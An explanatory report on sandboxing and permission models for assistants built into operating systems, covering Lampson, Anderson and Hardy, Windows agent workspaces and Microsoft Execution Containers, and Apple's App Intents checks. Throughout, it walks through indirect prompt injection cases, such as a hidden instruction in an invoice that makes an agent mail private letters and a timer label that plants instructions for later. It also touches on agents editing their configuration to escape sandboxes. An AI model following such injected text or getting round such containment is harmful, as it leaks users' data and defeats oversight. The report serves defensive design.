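# Sandboxing language models built into operating systems

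## The question, and how sandboxes and permissions work

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, network addresses and system functions it has been given. A permission model is the set of rules an operating system uses to decide which programs and accounts may use which data and functions, often after asking the user. Engineers designed both for ordinary software such as editors, browsers and games. Operating systems now also ship with, or host, assistants in which a language model reads a user's files and messages, runs code and acts in other programs on the user's device. Microsoft, Apple, Google, ByteDance and Anthropic have all built such assistants.

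Can sandboxes and permissions contain an assistant built into an operating system? Operating systems have decades of defences against malicious code, but an assistant can do equivalent harm through actions its permissions already allow, and the defences against that are much weaker. For example, a mail program that sends a private letter to a stranger breaks no rule that an ordinary operating system enforces.

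### The parts of an assistant

A language model cannot open a file on its own. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and repeatedly produces a likely next one. Inference software loads the model into memory and does the computation, either on the user's device or on a company's servers. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input and parses its output. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the input, and the model runs again.

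Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace this loop for a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness gathers descriptions of the available weather and spreadsheet tools, along with the user's location from stored notes. The model requests a forecast, which the harness fetches and appends. The model later requests to write to a file. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

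Besides the tools, the harness manages stored context and credentials. Stored context includes the conversation so far, long-term notes about the user, and skills, which are written instructions for a task, sometimes with programs attached. Some of this context is kept between tasks, so a malicious sentence that gets into the notes may still affect a task days later. Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens the harness uses to act in the user's mail, calendar or cloud storage.

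Developers often put security rules in the stored context too, as sentences telling the model what to refuse. Pirch and colleagues point out that these sentences only guide the model's output and that later text can override them. Only the harness or the operating system beneath it can enforce a restriction regardless of what the text contains.

People tend to confuse assistants that run locally with assistants supplied with the operating system. A local model runs inference on the user's own device, so the user doesn't have to send text to a company's servers for inference. But running locally doesn't determine who may assemble that text, and a local model attached to a mail tool can send mail just as well as a remote one. An assistant supplied with the operating system may use a local model, a remote one or both. It differs from other assistants in that one company controls both the harness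 and the operating system, and can build checks into either or give the assistant access that no ordinary app gets.

Some installed agents act with the user's authority. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) notes that applications on traditional desktop systems run with the user's privileges, while mobile systems isolate applications from one another. Coding agents follow the desktop model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025 and that people install on their own machines, also uses the user's permissions to work with local files, shell commands, mail and calendars.

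### How an operating system restricts a program

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly. Other programs reach files and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, so the kernel is a natural place to check them.

User accounts are the oldest such check. Every running program belongs to an account, and every file has a list of accounts that may read or change it. The kernel checks the program's account against the file's list. This protects users from each other but not from their own programs, because the kernel treats anything a program does as the user's own action.

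App permissions instead control access separately for each application. On a phone, an app declares in advance that it uses the contacts or the camera, and the user agrees or refuses. This works only if the user can judge whether the request fits the app's purpose. For example, a weather app that requests access to email looks suspicious. An assistant is meant to help with whatever the user types next, so almost any request looks reasonable.

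A system-call filter restricts a program further by listing the kernel functions it may use. A developer who knows that a document viewer only reads one file and draws on the screen can deny it everything else. Apple's Seatbelt, the sandbox mechanism on macOS, applies comparable rules to system capabilities. NVIDIA recommends restrictions at this level because a check inside the harness covers only the command that the harness itself starts, not any programs that command launches. The operating system's limits apply to every process in the sandbox. However, someone has to write the filter's list before the program runs, and an assistant that writes new scripts for each task may have a legitimate use for almost any kernel function.

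A container gives a group of programs its own view of the machine. On Linux it relies on namespaces, which provide a separate set of files, processes, user accounts and network connections, and on control groups, which cap resource use. The programs inside still share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let them out. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. This is the strongest of the common barriers, but it protects only what stays outside the virtual machine. If a user copies her mail password into it, programs there can use the password to log in to her mail account.

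Egress control, which limits where a program may send data over the network, usually accompanies these. It can keep a script from contacting an unknown server. It is less effective for messages because, as Pirch and colleagues observe, a messaging platform uses the same server to carry traffic to welcome and unwelcome recipients.

All these mechanisms rest on three assumptions: the program is known, its purpose is fixed, and any harm will involve an access that the rules forbid. The first two hold less well for an assistant, because its behaviour depends on text that arrives while it runs. The third fails less noticeably, for reasons that computer scientists described in the 1970s and 1980s.

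### Confinement, the reference monitor and the confused deputy

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on his own data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the service can do its job wrongly or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Preventing the leak is the confinement problem. Data can escape through storage that others can read, through legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and through covert channels, which are side effects that another program can measure, such as the load on the system. Total isolation would stop every leak, but it would forbid even calls to the operating system, and Lampson dismisses it as impractical.

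For legitimate channels, he proposes masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. Even a weaker measure, restricting the form of the bill, cuts what it can carry to a few bits or tens of bits. He also requires that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. An assistant fits both conditions poorly, because it keeps notes by design and its legitimate output is free text sent to an address that the model supplies.

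A year before, a panel working for the United States Air Force had set out what a trustworthy check would look like. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so the panel had to assume a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's solution, a mechanism called the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised accesses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Researchers still use these criteria to evaluate the defences of coding agents.

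The panel tried them on a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own region of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it did work on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Current agents have a similar weakness. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input, so whoever takes over that code can also access the rules.

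Even a perfect reference monitor only confines a program to the accesses authorised for the user on whose behalf the program runs. It does not check whether the user would approve of a particular access at that moment and for that reason.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how permissions can fail even when no rule is broken. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

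Each check had worked as designed. Hardy explains that the fault arose because the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The term "confused deputy" now means any program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can trick into using it on their behalf.

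### Prompt injection

An assistant is a deputy of this kind, and a worse one than the compiler. Hardy's remedy depends on the program keeping its sources of authority separate, but a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens. Prompt injection uses instructions in that sequence to steer the model against the user's wishes. It is indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads, such as a web page or an attachment.

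Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that invisible text on a web page could redirect the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser when the assistant read the page. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also said that likely targets included personal assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send replies.

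Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to two older attacks that also mix data with commands. In a buffer overflow, overlong input becomes instructions for the processor, and in SQL injection, input to a form becomes commands for a database. SQL injection can be cured because a database can treat a value strictly as a value, whatever characters it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that no such cure exists for current language models, because they do not distinguish internally between instructions and data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do by means outside the model.

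Training has nonetheless made attacks harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest early measurement, a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3 percent succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testing company Gray Swan has run more such contests through 2026. Their scenarios include stolen and destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

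By July, the success rate of prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 2.0 percent within fifteen attempts, according to the company's own figures, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1 percent on a single attempt and 20.0 percent within fifteen. The rate over repeated attempts matters because an attacker who can send one message can usually send more. OpenAI's tests also show why indirect injection matters most here. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed about 0.05 percent of the time when the attack came through the chat and 3.77 percent when it was hidden in content that an agent processes.

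The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best result so far, with no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of around 2 percent, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the problem since he named it in 2022, accepts that training works, yet still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He writes that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. Anderson made the same objection in 1972 to "tiger teams", the testers who tried to break into computer systems. If they fail, the security of the system is still unknown.

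### Four routes to harm

An assistant can cause harm in four ways. It may write and run bad code. It may install or launch bad code written by someone else. An attacker may use a malformed file to take over the assistant's own software. Or the assistant may do damage through actions it is permitted to take, without any malicious code.

Coding agents routinely run code they have written themselves, because they have to execute a program to find out whether it works. NVIDIA describes this as arbitrary code execution by design and notes that other agents are also moving towards throwaway scripts. An injected instruction or an unintentional error can affect what such a script does.

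Outside code often reaches an agent as a skill or as a package that a task appears to need. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw and similar agents, and Pirch and colleagues cite a count of hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. They also tested whether a skill could download more code and run it immediately, as a common kind of malware does. It could in three of the four agents they tested, and the test did not apply to the fourth.

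Malformed files are an older problem that need not involve the model. A harness has to decode documents, images and archives, and if a decoder mishandles memory, an attacker can use a specially crafted file to take control of it. Writing decoders in memory-safe languages removes much of this danger but has no effect on prompt injection.

A sandbox handles all of these kinds of malicious code by letting the code run but limiting what it can reach. The limits have to be complete. NVIDIA warns that start-up scripts and extensions often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that is allowed to edit its own configuration files can arrange for code to run outside the limits. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, correctly built sandboxes stopped the attacks aimed at the host system, but small errors exposed one agent's configuration and another's internal instructions.

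A sandbox may not prevent damage done through actions it permits. In the same tests, all four agents were successfully manipulated into sending messages to people they had no business contacting. One of them, NemoClaw, ran entirely inside a container with a filter on its network traffic. The filter blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses but let the unwanted message through, presumably because the agent needed the messaging service for its ordinary work. NVIDIA's guidance draws a similar line, treating manipulated output as out of scope and the user's responsibility.

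### The invoices and the accountant

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Total the invoices in my mail and send the sum to my accountant." One invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send some of the user's private correspondence to an outside address. The assistant has only the permissions the task requires.

| Step | What the assistant must reach | Rule that the system applies | Outcome |
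|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | The mailbox, since an invoice may be in any folder | May read the user's mail | Allowed |
| Open the attachments | Files from outside senders, and a program to decode them | May open attachments | Allowed |
| Extract the amounts | The model, which now receives the hidden text as well | May pass documents to the model | Allowed |
| Add them up | A short script in a sandbox | May run code in the sandbox | Allowed |
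| Look up the accountant | The address book | May read contacts | Allowed |
| Send the sum | The mail account and its server | May send mail as the user | Allowed |
| Send private letters to the outside address | The mail account and its server | May send mail as the user | Allowed |

The last two rows differ only in the recipient and the text of the message, and the rule doesn't refer to either. A stricter sandbox around the script wouldn't change anything, because the letters never pass through the script. Running the whole assistant in a virtual machine wouldn't change anything either if the assistant can still send mail.

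A finer rule would help somewhat. Pirch and colleagues suggest limiting which accounts a skill may contact, and a system could restrict outgoing mail to people in the address book. That would stop a message to a stranger, but the address book may well include the supplier who sent the invoice, along with many people who should not read the user's letters. This task needs a much narrower rule that allows only one message, to the accountant, containing one number. Such a rule is close to what Lampson meant by masking. Someone would have to derive it from the user's sentence before the model reads any invoice, and derive a different one for the next request. App permissions cannot express such a rule because a user grants them once for a whole application.

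Taking access away is the blunter option, and it can interfere with the task. Wu and colleagues, writing about applications for language-model systems in general, observed that such applications cannot simply run in sandboxes with limited access, because they need to know which other applications are available and to use user data and earlier conversations from outside their own boundary.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for spotting such cases, which is to look for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that has all three can leak the private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content, and Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination altogether. A mailbox provides all three in one tool because it holds private letters, anyone can write to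 it, and it can send mail. David C passes on a related suggestion, that a model reading material from some party should have only that party's privileges while doing so. Under that rule the assistant could read the supplier's invoice but could not then send mail in the user's name, so the sum would not reach the accountant without some further arrangement.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses hidden text that only changes the total. That attack doesn't need to send anything to the attacker, and the resulting message still satisfies the narrow rule that allows one number to go to one accountant. This is the other harm Lampson described, in which a service does its job wrongly, and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He noted that a wrong result at least leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

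## Windows: separate accounts, sessions and containers for agents

Microsoft began with the oldest of these mechanisms, the user account. In October 2025 it announced Copilot Actions, an experimental agent for Windows 11 that looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. It was intended for tasks such as organising files, updating documents and sending email. Such an agent would normally run in the user's own account, where the kernel can't distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving each agent its own account. The user shares files with that account much as she would with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer.

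### The agent workspace

The account is part of what Microsoft calls the agent workspace. The agent runs in a separate Windows session, which is a logged-in environment with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in hers. The agent has only a limited view of her desktop. According to Microsoft's support page for the preview, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a session is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. It is also a weaker barrier, because both sessions run on the same kernel.

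In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since the December 2025 preview builds, Windows has by default asked the user for consent when an agent requests access to these folders. The user can set each agent to "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow". According to Microsoft's description, each option covers all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent sort her holiday photographs also gives it access to her Documents folder.

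An agent's account doesn't need the user's consent to open folders that every logged-in user can open, or to use applications installed for all users. Agents can also use connectors. These are MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Connectors in Windows' own registry run inside the workspace by default, and Windows asks the user before letting an agent run them.

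The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the device. Microsoft requires a trusted signature on agents that integrate with Windows so that it can revoke and block those that misbehave.

Logging is less settled. Microsoft's principles are that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that Windows should be able to verify those actions with a tamper-evident audit log. These are requirements for the design, not a description of a working log. The separate account does at least let Windows attribute an action to the agent instead of the user. Microsoft also wants users to approve all requests for their data and all actions taken, but in its announcement it promises only that Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive steps. Asking about everything would probably fail anyway, since people who see too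 many prompts stop reading them.

### What a separate account changes

When Microsoft released the feature, it warned that malicious content in a document or in part of an application's interface can override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection (XPIA), another name for indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports the company's advice that only people who understand the security implications should enable the feature.

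A separate account limits the reach of both harms but does not prevent them. The agent cannot freely read the rest of the user's profile, where programs often keep settings and saved logins. But many people use the six folders to store documents that a thief would want.

Malware that an agent installs runs under a standard account without administrative rights, so it should not be able to alter the system or read another user's private files. Shared folders weaken this separation because the agent can write to Downloads and Desktop. If the user later opens a file the agent put there, the file runs with her permissions.

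Microsoft says that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, and that it will fix flaws in them according to its usual criteria for security fixes. That promise is meaningful for flaws that let an agent out of the workspace, but it presumably does not help when a document misleads an agent into misusing a folder it is allowed to open, because the agent never crosses the boundary.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

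The workspace offered one kind of separation. In June 2026 Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which offers several kinds under a single set of rules. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the motive is that agents often generate new code for each prompt and should be able to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session.

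A developer who uses MXC writes a JSON policy listing the folders that a program may read and those that it may also change. The policy also sets whether the program may make outgoing network connections, and whether it may use the clipboard or display windows. When the agent needs to run a command, the application passes the command and the policy to MXC, which translates the policy into the controls of the chosen isolation mechanism and starts the command under them. The application can then collect the output and discard the sandbox, or keep it for further commands.

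The operating system enforces the policy that limits an agent. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, the default on Windows builds on AppContainer, an existing sandbox for applications, while Seatbelt enforces the same policy on macOS and Bubblewrap does on Linux. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* gives the example of an agent that edits a website's code. It can work on the project's files but cannot read the user's personal documents or change its own permissions. This improves on the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, whose file-access rules had no such protection.

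How much a container protects depends on what the developer puts in it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, uses MXC for its local sandbox. According to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*, the commands that Copilot executes run inside the sandbox once the user turns it on. The harness that issues those commands does not necessarily run there too. If the harness opens a file itself, without starting a command, its access depends on its own rules and the account it runs under.

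Writing a good policy is also hard, because an agent may stop working if it can't reach a file that its developer forgot to allow. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Learning mode does the same but records each refusal, so the developer can see what the agent needed. Permissive mode records the same operations but lets them through. A policy built from these records may allow too much, since the program may have accessed things during the test that it shouldn't have.

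### Five kinds of separation

Process isolation is the lightest option. The program runs in the user's environment, but the files and network addresses it can reach are limited. Microsoft recommends this option for coding agents, where developers want quick responses. Session isolation, like the earlier agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard. This makes it harder for the agent to imitate a window on the user's screen or inject keystrokes into the user's programs. Microsoft's first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. By October, according to Clubic, agents could use graphical applications in session containers.

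Agents whose tools are built for Linux can run in Linux containers through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux software on Windows. A container ordinarily shares its host's kernel, but here the host is a virtual machine. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that Windows creates a Linux virtual machine with its own virtual disk for each container session.

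Micro-virtual machines are small virtual machines designed to start almost as fast as an ordinary program. Microsoft is adding hypervisor-backed isolation because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes that follows the project closely, reports the project's claim that one version starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory.

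The option furthest from the user's device is Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. An attacker who takes over the agent can't reach the user's device, and the company can discard the cloud machine. Any documents and logins the agent had there are still exposed.

| | Process | Session | Linux container | Micro-virtual machine | Cloud PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
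| Files | Listed folders, read-only or writable | Those open to the agent's account, subject to policy | Own virtual disk, plus any shared folders | Those placed in or shared with the machine | Those on the remote computer |
| Network | Policy limits outgoing traffic | Same connection as the user, unless policy limits it | Virtual network, routed through Windows | Only what the host provides | The remote computer's connection |
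| Clipboard and input | Policy limits clipboard and display | Separate | Outside the virtual machine unless shared | Outside the virtual machine unless shared | On the remote computer |
| Identity | Restricted process in the user's session | Own local or cloud account | Linux accounts inside, user's account outside | Depends on the application that starts it | Managed by the company |
| Kernel | Shared with the user | Shared with the user | Separate Linux kernel | Separate | Separate computer |
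| Cost | Lowest | Below a full virtual machine | A Linux virtual machine for each session | Above a process, below a full virtual machine | A hosted computer |
| Intended use | Code written by a model | Long tasks, work in graphical applications | Linux development tools | Sensitive data, untrusted outside code | Fleets of company agents |
| State in October 2026 | Available | Available | Available | Experimental | Available |

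None of these options, not even the cloud PC, limits what an agent can do with a mail account that it may use.

### What has shipped, and who has tested it

Microsoft warned in the project's documentation for the June preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and it admitted that some of the policies its tools generated were too permissive. On Windows, developers could not yet deny access to particular paths or filter traffic by host.

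Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, a day after removing the disclaimer. According to the personal notes on MXC, none of the isolation mechanisms changed when the disclaimer was removed, although Windows could by then enforce denied paths. The writer still treats MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker, and notes that the micro-virtual machines remain experimental and that GitHub itself describes Copilot's sandbox as a lighter form of isolation.

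The same policy also gives different protection on different systems. Willison pointed out in an online discussion of the release that the macOS version rejects rules for particular hostnames or network addresses, so developers have to send traffic through a proxy, a program that relays network requests, and filter it there.

JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026), a Brazilian press report, lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and LM Studio as already supporting MXC, and says products from Anthropic and Perplexity and Meta's personal agent Muse will follow. Microsoft had said in June that OpenClaw's main components ran on Windows with MXC, and that NVIDIA was also using MXC to bring OpenShell, its software for running agents safely, to Windows. We could not confirm from the published code or documentation that Codex uses MXC on Windows.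 Even when an agent supports MXC, a user may not have the sandbox switched on.

The controls for companies are less complete. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), Microsoft postponed two of them. One would use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to separate an agent's activity from an employee's. The other would let administrators impose MXC policies through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Some narrower controls exist. GitHub (2026) announced in June that companies could set Copilot's sandbox policy through Intune. Pogorelec (2026), in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, reports that administrators can disable Linux containers or restrict the registries from which users download them.

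Nobody seems to have publicly and independently tested Microsoft's assurances about MXC's isolation so far. In June, Origin published a detailed reading of the source code that covered ten isolation mechanisms but explicitly left open whether they work. After the October release, one participant in the online discussion claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Another had almost no confidence in the code because he thought its documentation read as if a language model had written it. Neither comment is strong evidence about whether the isolation works.

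The size of the code is a better reason for caution. A commenter counted about 350,000 lines, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even half of that is a lot to verify, and Windows itself would need verifying too. Much of the code serves other operating systems, so not every line matters to every sandbox. Still, Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and this code is too large for that. Because it is open source, outsiders can at least look for mistakes.

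### What a misled agent can do with a folder

Suppose the user with the invoices has saved them in Documents and asks a Windows agent to total them. She gives the agent access to her folders and lets it use her mail. One of the invoices contains hidden instructions.

If those instructions lead the agent to write a harmful script, a process container prevents the script from reading outside the listed folders or contacting a server that the policy excludes. A downloaded package or skill faces the same limits if the agent runs it in the container. An add-on that runs inside the harness faces them only if the developer has contained the harness too.

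If a malformed invoice takes over the decoder, the attacker's access depends on where the decoder runs. In the agent workspace, the agent's applications run under its own account, so the attacker gains that account's access, including any of the six folders the user has shared. If the harness decodes the file in the user's own session and runs only its commands in a container, the attacker may be able to reach everything the user can.

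The container helps least when the misled agent uses permissions it already has. The workspace's folder grant lets it read every document in the six folders, including tax returns and medical letters unrelated to the invoices. It can also overwrite or delete them, because the grant includes writing. A carefully written MXC policy would protect these files much better. It could let the agent read the invoice folder, make changes only in a separate results folder, and access nothing else. It would not stop the agent from reporting a false total.

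File rules also do not control what happens to a document's contents after the agent reads them. If the model runs on a company's servers, the text of the invoices must be sent there for the task. If the agent is also allowed to send mail, it can put the contents of any readable file in a message, as with the private letters in the earlier example. A separate identity makes it easier to establish afterwards that the agent sent the message, and a good log might show which document the agent read beforehand, but neither prevents the disclosure.

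On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a system for companies that gives an agent only the privileges it needs for a task, and only for a limited period, according to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026). Related controls continuously assess the agent's behaviour and can restrict or stop the agent, or require human approval. Temporary privileges come closer to what the invoice task needs than folder access that lasts until someone revokes it. The protection depends largely on how finely the system can define a privilege, because an agent allowed to send mail for ten minutes could still send private letters to a stranger.

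## Apple: declared actions and checks before each tool call

Apple gives its assistant, Siri, a list of particular actions, whereas Microsoft's containers put limits around an agent that can run almost any command. App developers declare the actions their apps can perform, such as deleting a photo or setting a timer. A language model chooses among these actions, and the operating system decides whether to ask the user before one runs. *Secure your app* (2026), a developer session from Apple's June conference, explains the risks of this design and its checks.

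### Actions that apps declare

Developers declare actions through App Intents, the framework that connects apps to Siri and to system features such as Spotlight search. Each declared action, or intent, has parameters and code in the app that carries it out. To work with the new version of Siri, which Apple calls Siri AI, an intent must also adopt a schema, Apple's template for a common kind of action. For example, an intent that deletes photos would adopt the deleteAssets schema. Siri's model can then call the intent as a tool and fill in its parameters.

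Many app actions have no schema. One developer pointed out that finance had none. In a question-and-answer session called the Apple Intelligence Group Lab, Apple (2026) suggested that such apps offer custom actions through Shortcuts, its automation app, or attach a set phrase to an action. They can also let Siri open a search inside the app. A user who asks a shopping app for a bicycle then gets search results and places the order herself.

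An app can't call another app's intents directly. Apple's engineers said that when an app indexes its content for Siri, only the system can use that index. So a malicious app can't directly trigger a mail app's actions through App Intents, but it may still be able to supply text that Siri reads.

### Choosing the action and choosing its parameters

Apple distinguishes two kinds of indirect prompt injection attack. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action the model calls. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and hidden text gets the model to open a malicious web page with the email's contents added to the address. In data poisoning, the attacker influences an action's parameters. For example, a user asks to send a message to her mother, and hidden text gets the model to make the attacker the recipient instead.

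A list of permitted actions limits action poisoning, because the model can't call anything that isn't on the list. It doesn't limit data poisoning, since the user requested the action. In the earlier invoice example, the extra message with the user's private letters is action poisoning, while hidden text that changes the total or the accountant's address is data poisoning.

To find out where an app is exposed, developers have to list what the model reads and what it can do. Apple demonstrates this with Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers with an agent that organises tea parties. The agent reads the user's calendar, which is untrusted because anyone can send her an invitation, and a feed where her friends can post anything. It can spend money by ordering tea, reveal private information by posting to a public feed, and delete photos, perhaps permanently.

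Apple cites Willison's lethal trifecta but widens its third element to any action with side effects, so that it also covers deleting the photos.

### When Siri asks the user

Apple attaches risk information to each schema, and an intent that adopts the schema inherits it, so developers don't rate the risk of their own schema-based actions. Actions that delete things, send data out or change shared content count as riskier. Before an intent runs, a risk evaluation component combines this fixed information with the current state of the system. If the resulting risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the intent doesn't run if the user declines. Apple doesn't list which parts of the system state count, so developers can't predict exactly when Siri will ask.

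Some of the information still has to come from the developer. In a session on advanced App Intents features, Apple (2026) explains that Siri treats an app's content as private to the user by default and may skip confirmation when changing it. For example, Siri might move a personal appointment without asking, but ask before moving a lunch with other attendees. To distinguish them, Siri needs the developer to declare which items are shared and keep that information up to date. If the developer forgets, Siri may change a shared item without asking, and the developer may not notice.

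Siri also works on a locked phone, so a thief could try to use it. Each schema therefore has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make the rule stricter but not weaker, because an app with a weaker rule won't build. This protects well against someone holding the phone, but it does little about hidden text in an email, since the user has usually unlocked the phone before asking about her mail.

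Custom actions without a schema have fewer automatic protections. In a forum thread, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer tells developers to request confirmation in the code for these actions. Developers also set whether the actions require an unlocked device.

### The timer's label

Even letting Siri set a timer without asking the user can be risky, because the createTimer schema has an optional text label and the model decides what to write in it. In an attack Apple describes, the model reads a document with hidden instructions, which get it to set a timer whose label contains further instructions. When the user later asks Siri to list her timers, the model reads the label, including the attacker's instructions.

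The user may have closed the original document long before the second request, and nothing about that request looks risky. The attack works because the label stores text between requests. Lampson's ban on memory between calls would have prevented it, but would also make the timer much less useful, since it couldn't keep its label. Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, points out that the same applies to any otherwise harmless tool with a text field that the model can write to. Lists of approved actions tend to miss this because approval is based on each action's immediate effect.

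Apple uses the current state of the system to determine whether Siri must ask the user before acting. Siri might set a timer without asking in one situation but ask first in another, presumably when the model has just read something from outside. Information-flow control would go further by recording, for example, that the timer's label came from an untrusted document.

### Checks in an app's own agent

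Developers can also build their own agents with the Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to Apple's language models. For these agents, the developer writes the checks as callbacks, functions that the framework runs at fixed points.

The onToolCall callback runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool starts. If the callback throws an error, the tool doesn't run. In Apple's Loose Leaf example, the callback checks the name of the requested tool. If it is the one that orders tea, the app asks the user to confirm, and the callback throws an error if the user refuses.

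Every tool call passes through this one place, so the developer doesn't have to build a check into each tool. Apple's documentation page *Composing dynamic sessions with instructions and profiles* explains how nested profiles combine. A profile is a bundle of instructions, tools and settings. A setting in an inner profile overrides the same setting in an outer one, but if both profiles have a callback that checks tool calls, both callbacks run. A developer therefore can't accidentally cancel a general check by adding a specific one.

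The model can't make a tool call without passing this check, as Anderson's reference monitor requires. Anderson also requires protection from tampering, which the check lacks because the callback is part of the app. Someone who took over the app through a flaw in its code could presumably get around the check, as with the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined. Siri's risk evaluation is less exposed to this because it is part of the system.

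Apple's sample code also shows how much depends on the developer. It lets every tool run without confirmation except the one that orders tea. If the developer later adds a tool that makes payments, that tool will run unconfirmed until she updates the check. Listing the tools that may run freely and asking the user to confirm all others would be safer. The sample's confirmation function also receives no details of the order. Apple tells developers to write their own version. That version needs to show the parameters, because a user who sees only "Order tea?" can't notice that hidden text has changed the quantity.

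A second callback, historyTransform, rewrites the model's input before each call to the model, including the repeated calls within one task. A developer can use it to replace sensitive data with a placeholder, so the model never receives the data and can't leak it. This only works for data the task doesn't need. An agent could total the invoices without seeing the suppliers' bank details, but it would need the amounts.

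The rewriting applies to a single model call, and the stored transcript keeps the original text. According to Apple, each profile can also have its own view of that transcript. The developer therefore has to remove the sensitive data in every profile that shouldn't have access to it.

According to the same documentation, the app can change the model's instructions and tools before every request. Apple presents this mainly as a way to manage context, but it could also improve security. For instance, Loose Leaf could remove the tool for ordering tea once the agent has read the public feed.

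### Fixed checks first, markers second

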